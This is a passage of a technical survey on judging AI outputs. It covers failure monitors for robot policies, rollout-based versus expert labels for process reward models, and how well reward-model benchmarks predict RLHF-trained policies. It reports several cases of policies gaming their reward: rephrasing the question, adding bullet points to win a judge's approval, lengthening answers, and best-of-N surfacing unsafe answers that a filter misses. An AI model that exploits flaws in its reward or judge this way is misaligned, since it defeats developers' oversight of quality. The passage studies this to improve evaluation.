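The point of no return therefore depends on who takes over. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this directly for alarms on vision-language-action models. When the robot's own policy continued, 14 failures had a clear last recoverable state, at a median of step 44 out of 220. That state typically came 7 steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object and 34 steps before the drop, so the run was usually lost well before anything looked wrong. Allowing a wider range of interventions changed the results substantially. Across four policy settings, monitors often raised the alarm only after the last recoverable state.

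Li, Zhao and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise when a run had gone off course, then used it to test two interventions. On the second platform, π0.5 recovered from off-course situations 64.4% of the time without intervention. The recovery rate was 77.0% when each alarm triggered a 30-step rewind of the simulation, and 75.5% when each alarm gave control for 30 steps to a policy trained on other policies' successful recoveries. A physical robot that has knocked over a cup cannot rewind, so only the second intervention is available to it.

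## Judges of reasoning steps: rollout labels against correctness labels

A language model is much easier to restart partway through a task than a robot, because its state is only text. An evaluator can cut off a solution to a maths problem at any step, let a model finish it several times and count the correct answers. Developers use these counts as labels to train process reward models, because checking final answers is far cheaper than paying experts to read every step. But a model can fail after a correct step or succeed after a wrong one, so these rollout labels can disagree with an expert's labels even when neither is mistaken. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses "process reward model" for both judges of whether a step is correct and judges of whether the solution will end in a correct answer.

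### Soft and hard labels

Most later work follows the recipe in *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). A model called the completer continues a partial solution K times. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The *hard label* is 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise.

Let p be the completer's chance of success from that point, which is 1 − F^π(s) with the completer as π. The soft label averages p for any K, and a larger K only makes it more precise. The hard label is 1 with probability

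1 − (1 − p)^K

which approaches 1 as K grows, unless p is exactly zero. With enough continuations, the hard label therefore shows only whether the completer can succeed at all. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use the same formula for the success rate of a "Best-of-K" policy, which writes K solutions and always picks a correct one if there is one. A hard label is thus one observation of a policy stronger than the completer, and raising K changes which policy it describes.

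An example problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. The answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, because 16 numbers are divisible by both. One solution starts with the correct count of 33 multiples of 3, and another starts with an incorrect count of 34. A weak completer usually fails to subtract the 16. A strong one often corrects the 34, because 34 × 3 is more than 100. The table gives invented success rates for each.

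| First step | Completer | Chance of success (average soft label) | Chance that the hard label is 1, K = 8 | Chance that the hard label is 1, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (33) | Weak | 0.20 | 83% | 100% |
| Wrong (34) | Weak | 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| Correct (33) | Strong | 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong (34) | Strong | 0.70 | 100% | 100% |

The correct step gets a soft label of only 0.20 from the weak completer, which makes mistakes later in the solution. The wrong step gets 0.70 from the strong completer, which repairs the error later. Sampling more continuations would leave both soft labels about the same. With hard labels, extra continuations make the correct step more likely to be labeled correct, but they do the same for the wrong step.

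Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they hand-labelled 160 steps from solutions to grade-school problems. With four continuations per step, hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched the human labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attribute to the completer recovering from wrong steps. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels as continuations were added. This improvement is plausible on easy problems, where a good completer nearly always succeeds after a correct step, but it may not hold on hard ones.

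### What an expert's label measures

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of step judges. It has 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution or found no errors. They marked only the first wrong step because later steps can follow correctly from a wrong number, which makes it unclear whether to call those steps correct.

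A judge's score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often it finds the exact first error in flawed solutions, and how often it passes fully correct ones. A judge that passes everything therefore scores zero. The benchmark calls this score F1, although it doesn't use precision.

Zheng and colleagues also counted how many solutions with a correct final answer contained an error. The share was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. At the end of such a solution the model has already succeeded, so a perfect on-policy judge would report no risk of failure, while a perfect ProcessBench judge would report an error.

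Expert labels often stand in for F*, but here they measure something else. The best possible solver can cross out a wrong step and start again, so F* is close to zero for almost any unfinished solution, even one that contains an error. If c is 1 when a partial solution contains an error and 0 when it does not, the familiar identity becomes

F̂ − c = (F̂ − F^π) + (F^π − c)

Unlike the policy gap, the last term can be positive or negative. It is 0.80 − 0 = +0.80 for the weak completer after the correct step, and 0.30 − 1 = −0.70 for the strong completer after the wrong step. The two labels also change differently over time. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness over everything written so far, so a solution stays wrong once it contains an error, though its chance of success can still rise if the model repairs the error.

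### Rollout, language-model and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. Their own rollout labels were hard labels from eight continuations. A 72-billion-parameter model produced the language-model labels by judging each step of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, an existing public dataset. They tested each judge on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, in which a model writes eight solutions to a problem and the judge picks one.

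| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders when the older rollout data is excluded. The best-of-8 differences are small, and no judge beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). But the ProcessBench differences are large and in the direction one would expect from the references. ProcessBench grades correctness, which the human and language-model labels describe. Best-of-8 grades only the final answer, so picking a solution with flawed reasoning and a correct answer counts as a success.

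The fairest comparison is between the new rollout labels and the language-model labels, since both cover the same solutions. On fully correct OlympiadBench solutions, the judge trained on rollout labels passed only 41%, while the judge trained on language-model labels passed 97%. The low pass rate would be expected if the completers often failed after correct steps on hard problems. On GSM8K, where such failures should be rarer, the new rollout labels gave the highest score, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for language-model labels.

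Rollout labels can also make a judge too lenient. The judge trained on *Math-Shepherd* data passed 94% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but located the first error in only 7% of the flawed ones. It found the error in 1.2% of the Omni-MATH solutions that had a correct answer but flawed reasoning, compared with 28.2% for the judge trained on human labels.

The best-of-8 figures probably understate what the rollout-trained judges can do. Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which makes sense if each score is the chance that one step is correct. If each score is instead the chance of eventual success, three steps at 0.8 give a product of 0.51, even though the solution's chance of success is 0.8. In a separate comparison, they found that the last step's score alone worked much better for rollout-trained judges, while the product or the minimum worked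 better for the other judges.

#### Keeping only the labels that agree

Their remedy for bad rollout labels is a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollout labels and the language-model labels put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A judge trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language-model labels.

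Zhang and colleagues then applied the filter to 3 million solutions, and half survived. The 7-billion-parameter judge trained on these scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, finally beating the majority vote. Hard and soft labels had worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. They argue that a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes correct steps harder to tell from wrong ones. Requiring more than one successful continuation for a positive label also made results worse.

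The filter removes many cases in which the completer's weakness or its repairs distorted the label. It misses an error when the language model fails to detect it and the completer still reaches the right answer, because both sources then label the step correct. It also keeps mostly solutions in which correctness and chance of success agree, so the judge is trained on few examples where they differ.

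### What more continuations can fix

Eight continuations give a rough estimate of p. The soft label can take only nine values, and its standard error is 18 percentage points if p is 50%. Halving that error takes four times as many continuations. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* that these labels are unbiased estimates of the completer's chance of success and are noisiest when that chance is near 50%. They trained judges to predict a distribution over the possible labels instead of a single number, which improved results by about one to two points with almost no overhead.

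Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, have the judge report how much to trust its own estimate. For each step it gives an expected success rate μ and a concentration κ, which together define a Beta distribution over p. The standard deviation is

√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

so an estimate of 50% has an uncertainty of 25 points if κ is 3 and 5 points if κ is 99. In training, the judge has to make the observed count likely, such as 12 successes in 16 continuations, and doesn't have to match 0.75 exactly. Across four base models, this raised best-of-16 accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard judge. A system that stopped generating solutions once one was reliably ahead used up to 34% fewer tokens than a fixed best-of-16, with higher accuracy.

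*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models label errors as random flips, from correct to wrong or back, at a constant rate. With a flip rate of 10%, a solution whose steps are all correct will tend to have a few steps labelled wrong. A solution with mixed labels may therefore be informative or just noisy, and the paper adds a reliability signal to help tell which. Random flips are a reasonable model of sampling noise, but not of a weak completer's failures, which are concentrated on hard problems and all push the labels down. Collecting more of the same data does not average those failures out.

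*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares hard labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K. Accuracy was between 61% and 67% for every completer, and a larger sampling budget did not fix the mismatch. Model size did not help much either. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.55, while a maths model with 1.5 billion had 0.70.

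To deal with repairs, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step in question. This raised F1 for all seven completers, by up to 16 points. A failure after a correct step is harder to detect, because the failed continuation does not show whether the step caused the failure. For these cases, they replaced a label during training with the judge's own prediction when the two differed greatly. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones, and to 57.4 with both changes. The second change assumes that the label is usually wrong when there is a large disagreement, which is a less safe assumption when the judge is poor.

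Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid sampling noise by labelling steps without continuations. They measure how much a step raises a model's probability for the correct answer, then subtract the average rise for several wrong answers. Labelling took 84% less time than with eight rollouts per step, and a judge trained on these labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, another test of step judges, compared with 38.8 for the rollout-trained one. But the labels still depend on one model's probabilities, so a different model could give different labels for the same step.

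### When a different model finishes the solution

Even a perfect estimate of the completer's chance of success can be wrong for the model that developers deploy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly. If r is the judge's estimate, q₁ the completer's chance of success and q₂ the deployed model's,

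r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

This is the stale-policy calculation from the warehouse example, with a different model in place of an older one. Sampling more continuations from the completer reduces label noise, which can shrink the first bracket but does not affect the second.

Qiao and colleagues looked for both judge error and solver weakness in problems that combine text and images. When they tested the judge against the same kind of labels it had trained on, its errors centred on zero for a familiar set of problems and were much larger for an unfamiliar one. When they had a weak model with 2 billion parameters finish the solutions, the judge overestimated that model's success on both sets. The weaker solver is the likely cause of the overestimate on the familiar set. The overestimate was larger on the unfamiliar set, but it combines judge error with the effect of the weaker solver,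 and separating the two would require rollouts of the original completer from the same partial solutions.

Their own judge averages several estimates, giving more weight first to those that best fit held-out rollout counts and then to lower ones. Its average squared error on four benchmarks was 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a standard judge, and best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. Favoring low estimates helps when the deployed model is weaker than the completer. If the deployed model is stronger, q₁ − q₂ is negative and the same adjustment could increase the error.

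A more direct solution is to run the deployed model. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that leading process reward models overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker solvers and harder problems. They find this unsurprising because the judge's input doesn't identify the model that will finish the solution. For each solver, they collected rollouts from partial solutions and retrained the judge's last layer to predict low, middle and high estimates of that solver's success rate.

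This matters most when the score determines how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability C of at least one success is

log(1 − C)/log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 99%, a judge that reports p = 50% calls for 7 attempts. If the true rate is 10%, the solver needs 44, and 7 attempts will produce a correct answer only 52% of the time. Best-of-N selection is less sensitive, because an error that raises every score without changing their order has no effect on which solution wins.

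*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) extends this approach so that a user can ask for an estimate at any confidence level without retraining. The extension substantially improved calibration for judges that already ranked partial solutions reliably. Both methods estimate F^π for a specific policy, so each solver needs a new set of rollouts.

### Progress under a separate prover

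Setlur and colleagues deliberately use a policy other than the one they want to improve. Their starting point is that a soft label gives a step credit for the position it inherited. A step that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55% gets a higher label than one that raises it from 30% to 50%. They therefore measure the change, called the *advantage*:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

V^μ(s) is the chance that a policy μ succeeds from the partial solution s, and Q^μ(s, a) is its chance after step a. The *base policy* π writes the steps, and the *prover* μ tries to complete the solution from them. The total score for a step is the base policy's chance of success plus a multiple of the prover's advantage.

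The base policy isn't useful as its own prover in reinforcement learning, because standard training already uses its advantages. A very weak prover fails whatever the step, so every advantage is close to zero. A very strong prover is also unsuitable, because it succeeds even after a useless or mistaken step. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's success rates as rewards, the trained models learned only to rephrase the question.

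The divisibility example shows why a prover of intermediate strength is more informative. The hard-label columns also give the success rates of Best-of-K provers built from the weak completer. The gap in success rate between the correct step and the wrong one is 15 points for a single attempt, about 50 points for K = 8 and 4 points for K = 64. The best K depends on the base policy, and a policy that rarely succeeds needs a larger K.

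Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the base policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the base policy might take, and falls if the prover and the base policy tend to disagree about which steps are good. It does not depend directly on the prover's success rate, so a weaker prover can help improve a stronger base policy.

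The experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH problems. For the smallest model, a Best-of-4 prover guided search better than Best-of-2 or Best-of-32. For the largest, the 9-billion model was a better prover than the 27-billion model itself. Search with these scores was over 8% more accurate than using a whole-answer reward model to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the gain in accuracy was over 7%. The smallest model was the best prover there for both the 2-billion and 9-billion policies.

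Lee and colleagues also trained a judge on labels of this kind, as a comparison for their own method. It scored 49.6 on PRMBench, 11 points above the judge trained on plain rollouts, though its labels took 2.4 times as many tokens to produce. This is some evidence that progress tracks correctness better than the raw chance of success does. But a judge that learned these progress scores perfectly would still look inaccurate when graded against either F^π or an expert's labels, because the scores measure something different from both.

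### Correctness or chance of success

Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and should not change with the model that continues from it. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view, and reserve the name "value model" for judges that predict future success. Correctness labels also stay valid when developers replace the solver, and they expose flawed reasoning behind a correct answer, which rewards based only on final answers would reinforce. Anyone who will rely on the argument itself, such as a reader of a proof, needs a judge that assesses correctness.

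Setlur and colleagues reply that the purpose of a step score is to get more correct final answers. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a correct answer, and a judge that scores correctness would discourage some of these. It would also give full marks to a step that only restates the question.

Correctness is also hard to establish. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators reference solutions and still had to discard about 30% of the cases, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on only 48%. Training a judge on automatically guessed step labels instead can work badly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a judge trained this way, and the best result in its comparison came from a model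 with large-scale step annotation.

In early work, Wang and colleagues found that their judge, trained on rollout labels, picked better MATH solutions than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They attribute this to a training set four times as large and a closer match to the solver, which was a LLaMA model, whereas the humans had labelled GPT-4's solutions. But such a judge's advantage over majority voting can disappear as the solver improves. On a 500-problem MATH test, selection by their judge scored 37.3% against 35.1% for majority voting before the solver's reinforcement learning, and 41.1% against 42.3% afterwards. A judge trained on correctness labels might also have done poorly on the new solutions, so the reversal does not show that the rollout labels were the cause.

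Chance of success is the better target for deciding whether a known model should continue, restart or get more attempts, because you cannot tell from a correctness label what that model will do next. If people will use the reasoning, or if the judge must still work after the solver is replaced, correctness is the better target.

Developers can also collect both labels and study the cases where the two differ, which a consensus filter discards. ProcessBench already marks the first error in each flawed solution, so an evaluator could run any solver from just before and just after that error. The failure rate from before the error measures how often the solver goes wrong after sound reasoning, and the success rate from after it measures how often the solver recovers.

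## Reward-model benchmarks against the policies trained on them

Most reward models score a finished answer instead of each step. Benchmarks test them on stored answers, usually written by a mix of other models, with gold labels marking the better ones. Developers then use the reward model to score new answers from their own policy. A reward model that does well on the benchmark may do less well here, either because the policy's answers differ from the stored ones or because training a policy requires more than ranking answers correctly.

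Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one. The standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns two scores r₁ and r₂ into the probability that the first answer is the better one:

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Only the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A single score has no fixed meaning, so an evaluator cannot compare it with a failure rate the way they would compare F̂ with F^π. Benchmarks therefore test whether the model ranks answers correctly, using *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score.

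Developers mainly use the scores for best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged, and for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. Most RLHF systems also penalise the policy for moving far from where it started.

### Gold labels and the two references

A gold label, like the oracle reference, does not depend on the policy in use. F^π and F* describe what could still happen, but no policy can change a finished answer, so the two failure probabilities are equal and the policy gap is zero. If the gold label is right, any disagreement with it is the reward model's error. In this respect, a benchmark of finished answers is easier to interpret than one of half-finished solutions.

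The policy determines which answers the reward model scores. A reward model that misjudges only poetry makes no errors when scoring a policy that writes only code. During training, the reward model's errors also change the policy, which then writes different answers.

The quality of the trained policy resembles the on-policy reference, but it mixes in the training run. Let J be the true average quality of a policy's answers and J* the best achievable. Let π_r be the policy that would maximise the reward model's score, and π the policy that training actually produced. Then

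J* − J(π) = [J* − J(π_r)] + [J(π_r) − J(π)]

The first bracket is the quality lost by pursuing the reward model's score instead of true quality. The second is the quality lost or gained by not fully maximising that score. Suppose the best achievable quality is 70, a perfect maximiser would reach only 40 because it exploits flaws in the scoring, and a short training run reaches 60. The shortfall is (70 − 40) + (40 − 60) = 10 points, so a badly flawed reward model looks good because training was incomplete. The starting policy affects the second bracket because it influences how far a run gets on a fixed budget.

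Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to judging reward models by the policies they train because doing so takes a lot of resources and makes faults in the reward model hard to separate from faults in the optimisation. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, study a related problem. A reward model learned together with a good policy may still fail when developers reuse it to train a new one, so a good policy is weak evidence of a good reward model.

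### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a benchmark predicts performance in both uses. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

In the best-of-N test, 113 reward models scored 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. A high correlation is to be expected, because picking the best of the benchmark's four stored answers is nearly the same task as picking the best of 16 new ones.

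They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of knowledge and skill. Nine of the reward models came from the same model lineage as the policy and had training prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tests. Across these nine reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and downstream performance is about −0.26 for PPO and 0.71 for best-of-16 sampling. Without the lowest-scoring reward model, the best-of-16 correlation falls to about 0.35.

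The nine reward models may still differ in quality despite the plateau. All the policies started from the same model, so a weak starting policy cannot explain differences between them, but it could explain why none scored above 61. A version of Tulu trained on the same preference data without a reward model reached 60.3. Malik and colleagues also reported the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings, so their scores would not reveal whether a reward model ruined the policy later in the run.

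At the bottom of the scale, the benchmark did predict training results. Three more reward models from the same lineage scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1, and the policies trained on them reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The last reward model did much worse than guessing, and the group included models deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Because the starting policy was the same and the training was similar, the poor policies point to poor reward models.

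#### Changing the reward model's starting point

The link broke down when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. The table shows reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through their data, and it includes both runs where two used the same recipe. Tulu and Skywork are collections of preference pairs.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
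|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 58.9 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Both | 72.6, 72.1 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With both data sets, building the reward model from Llama instead of Tulu raised its benchmark score by more than four points but removed most of the policy's gain from training. The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model improved by only 0.4 points. "Different lineage" here refers only to later training, since Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same Llama base model. The last row shows the separate, smaller problem of a reward model trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO.

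The best-of-16 column shows how the reward models did on answers from the untrained policy. The Llama-based ones did best, so they could evidently recognise good answers from Tulu. They may have done worse in PPO because the policy changed and began to write answers that they misjudged, or because they scored its typical answers too much alike. Malik and colleagues do not establish which explanation is right. The gap remained when they repeated the PPO runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern, so the researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

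### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a reward model that ranks answers accurately can still be a poor choice for training. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. It makes answers that score above average more likely and those below average less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. If the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same score, training barely changes the policy.

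A hypothetical policy writes a good answer half the time and a mediocre one the other half, and almost never writes nonsense. Two reward models both rank these answers correctly. The first scores the good answer 0.51, the mediocre one 0.49 and nonsense −1, so nearly all of its range separates the other two answers from nonsense, which the policy almost never writes. The second scores them 0.9, 0.1 and −1, and it pushes the policy towards the good answer 40 times as strongly because the gap between the good and mediocre answers is 0.8 instead of 0.02.

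Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across answers sampled from the policy. Their first theorem says that the time needed for the average reward to rise by a set amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of ten. This applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. The proof has to rule out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration, and does so by showing that the slope of the objective cannot steepen quickly when the variance is low.

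A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes true quality rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise fast. The inaccurate model singles out one good answer and misranks the rest. Even then, the time within which the improvement is guaranteed is inversely proportional to how often the starting policy writes that answer, so a weak policy can make training slow whatever the reward model.

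The third theorem is that the best reward model differs between policies. Suppose X and Y are both good answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to X while another gives a high score only to Y. A policy that sometimes writes X but almost never Y learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes Y but almost never X. No single ranking of reward models can be right for both policies, even though both can be equally good at the start. The second and third theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, and all three assume exact gradients.

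#### The experiments

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public data set. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding information.

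| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on stored answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version had perfect accuracy but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across the six reward models, the rise in true quality after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because there were only six models and one was built to be accurate but slow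 to improve the policy.

They also trained a policy directly on ArmoRM, the true reward. If that policy is poor too, the starting policy or the training run is at fault. But during the first couple of passes, a learned reward model improved true quality faster than ArmoRM did. Training on the true reward therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a short run can achieve, and a learned reward model's shortfall relative to it can be negative, as the policy gap can be when a policy can beat the chosen ideal. In longer runs, the learned reward models stopped improving true quality sooner than ArmoRM did, and true quality sometimes fell.

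A second experiment used four public reward models with several starting policies. The best reward model depended on the policy, as the third theorem predicts. For every policy, the reward model with the highest variance produced the biggest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match. High variance makes a policy change quickly, but the reward model must also be accurate for those changes to improve true quality.

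### Errors that help

A reward model's error against the gold label can speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a prompt with one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. If the policy already writes the mediocre answer far more often than the excellent one, training on these true values first moves almost all the probability onto the mediocre answer. Progress then stalls, because a policy that nearly always writes one answer gets little information about the others. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this stall. A benchmark would penalize that reward model for a serious error, but a policy trained on it can reach the excellent answer sooner by an arbitrarily large margin. The proof covers a simplified policy and a single prompt.

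A similar effect appeared when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, with instructions such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each instruction followed, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that one under the half-credit reward, but it learned both under the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, the policy tended to learn both under either reward.

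Shang and colleagues used the theory to revise pairwise accuracy. Their version does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's current average, since training will make that answer rarer. The same reward model can therefore get different scores for different policies. Across 13 reward models and four starting policies, the revised measure usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did. Its correlation with that gain was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

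### Two judges with the same benchmark scores

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same way. The table also shows *spurious correctness*, the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons do not match those in a reference judgment.

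| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues attribute this difference to the judges' reasons for their verdicts. For example, a judge might correctly choose the kinder of two replies to an upset user, but only because that reply has bullet points. When the judge is tested on stored answers, this verdict counts as correct, but a policy trained with that judge can earn a high score by adding bullet points without being kind.

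This design holds the starting policy and the training method fixed, so the judge is the likely cause of the difference. It does not show that RRM-32B would ruin every policy, or that a shorter run would have collapsed. A more controlled test by Lai and colleagues also suggests that the judge matters. They trained pairs of judges from the same model on the same data, rewarding one for correct verdicts alone and the other only when its reasons also matched. For the 14-billion-parameter judges, checking the reasons raised the trained policy's average from 59.4 to 61.7, while the two judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 differed by less than a point.

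The paper proposes a *fidelity score*, the share of cases in which a judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. Its correlation with the trained policies' average scores was between 0.92 and 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. Much of this gap comes from RRM-32B. Among the six other judges, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity, and for accuracy it was 0.81 on HelpSteer3 and about 0.65 on the other two benchmarks. Accuracy therefore predicted ordinary differences between judges fairly well but did not predict the very poor result from training on RRM-32B. Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether other judges matched them, so a judge with different but valid reasons could lose marks.

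*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar result with ordinary reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, all used in the same training recipe. Benchmark scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not always give a better policy, and a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with the largest.

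### What a low test error guarantees

A reward model's low average error on a test set limits its error on a trained policy's answers only if the two sets of answers are similar. Suppose the average test error is ε, and no answer is more than C times as common from the policy as in the test set. The average error on the policy's answers is then at most C × ε. But training is meant to make rare, high-scoring answers common, which raises C. If the trained policy gives half its probability to an answer that made up one in 10,000 of the test answers, C is at least 5,000. Even an average test error of 0.001 then gives a bound of at least 5, which is useless if errors can't exceed 1.

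Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove that best-of-N can fail in this way without any training. In their example, a policy writes a safe answer almost always and an unsafe one with probability ε. A learned safety filter wrongly passes the unsafe answer, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. Both models have tiny average errors because the unsafe answer is so rare. But best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability

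1 − (1 − ε)^N

If ε is one in a thousand, drawing 3,000 candidates gives a 95% chance of an unsafe result. A test set of 100 answers from the same policy has about a 90% chance of not containing the unsafe answer.

Short training runs are safer when the reward model has errors. Shang and colleagues prove that if a reward model is wrong only about answers that the starting policy rarely writes, the trained policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced. But those answers must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer. In the simplest version of their setting, each extra unit of training time makes this requirement about 22,000 times stricter. The guarantee shows why a few passes through the data can be harmless when a long run is not, but its constants are too severe for a developer to use it to decide when to stop.

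### Distances between reward functions

One can also compare the reward model directly with the true reward, leaving policies out of the measurement. However, the difference between their values is a poor measure of whether they rank policies alike. Skalse and colleagues point out that doubling every reward changes the values a lot but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, whereas a reward close to zero everywhere is numerically close to its negative but ranks policies in the opposite order.

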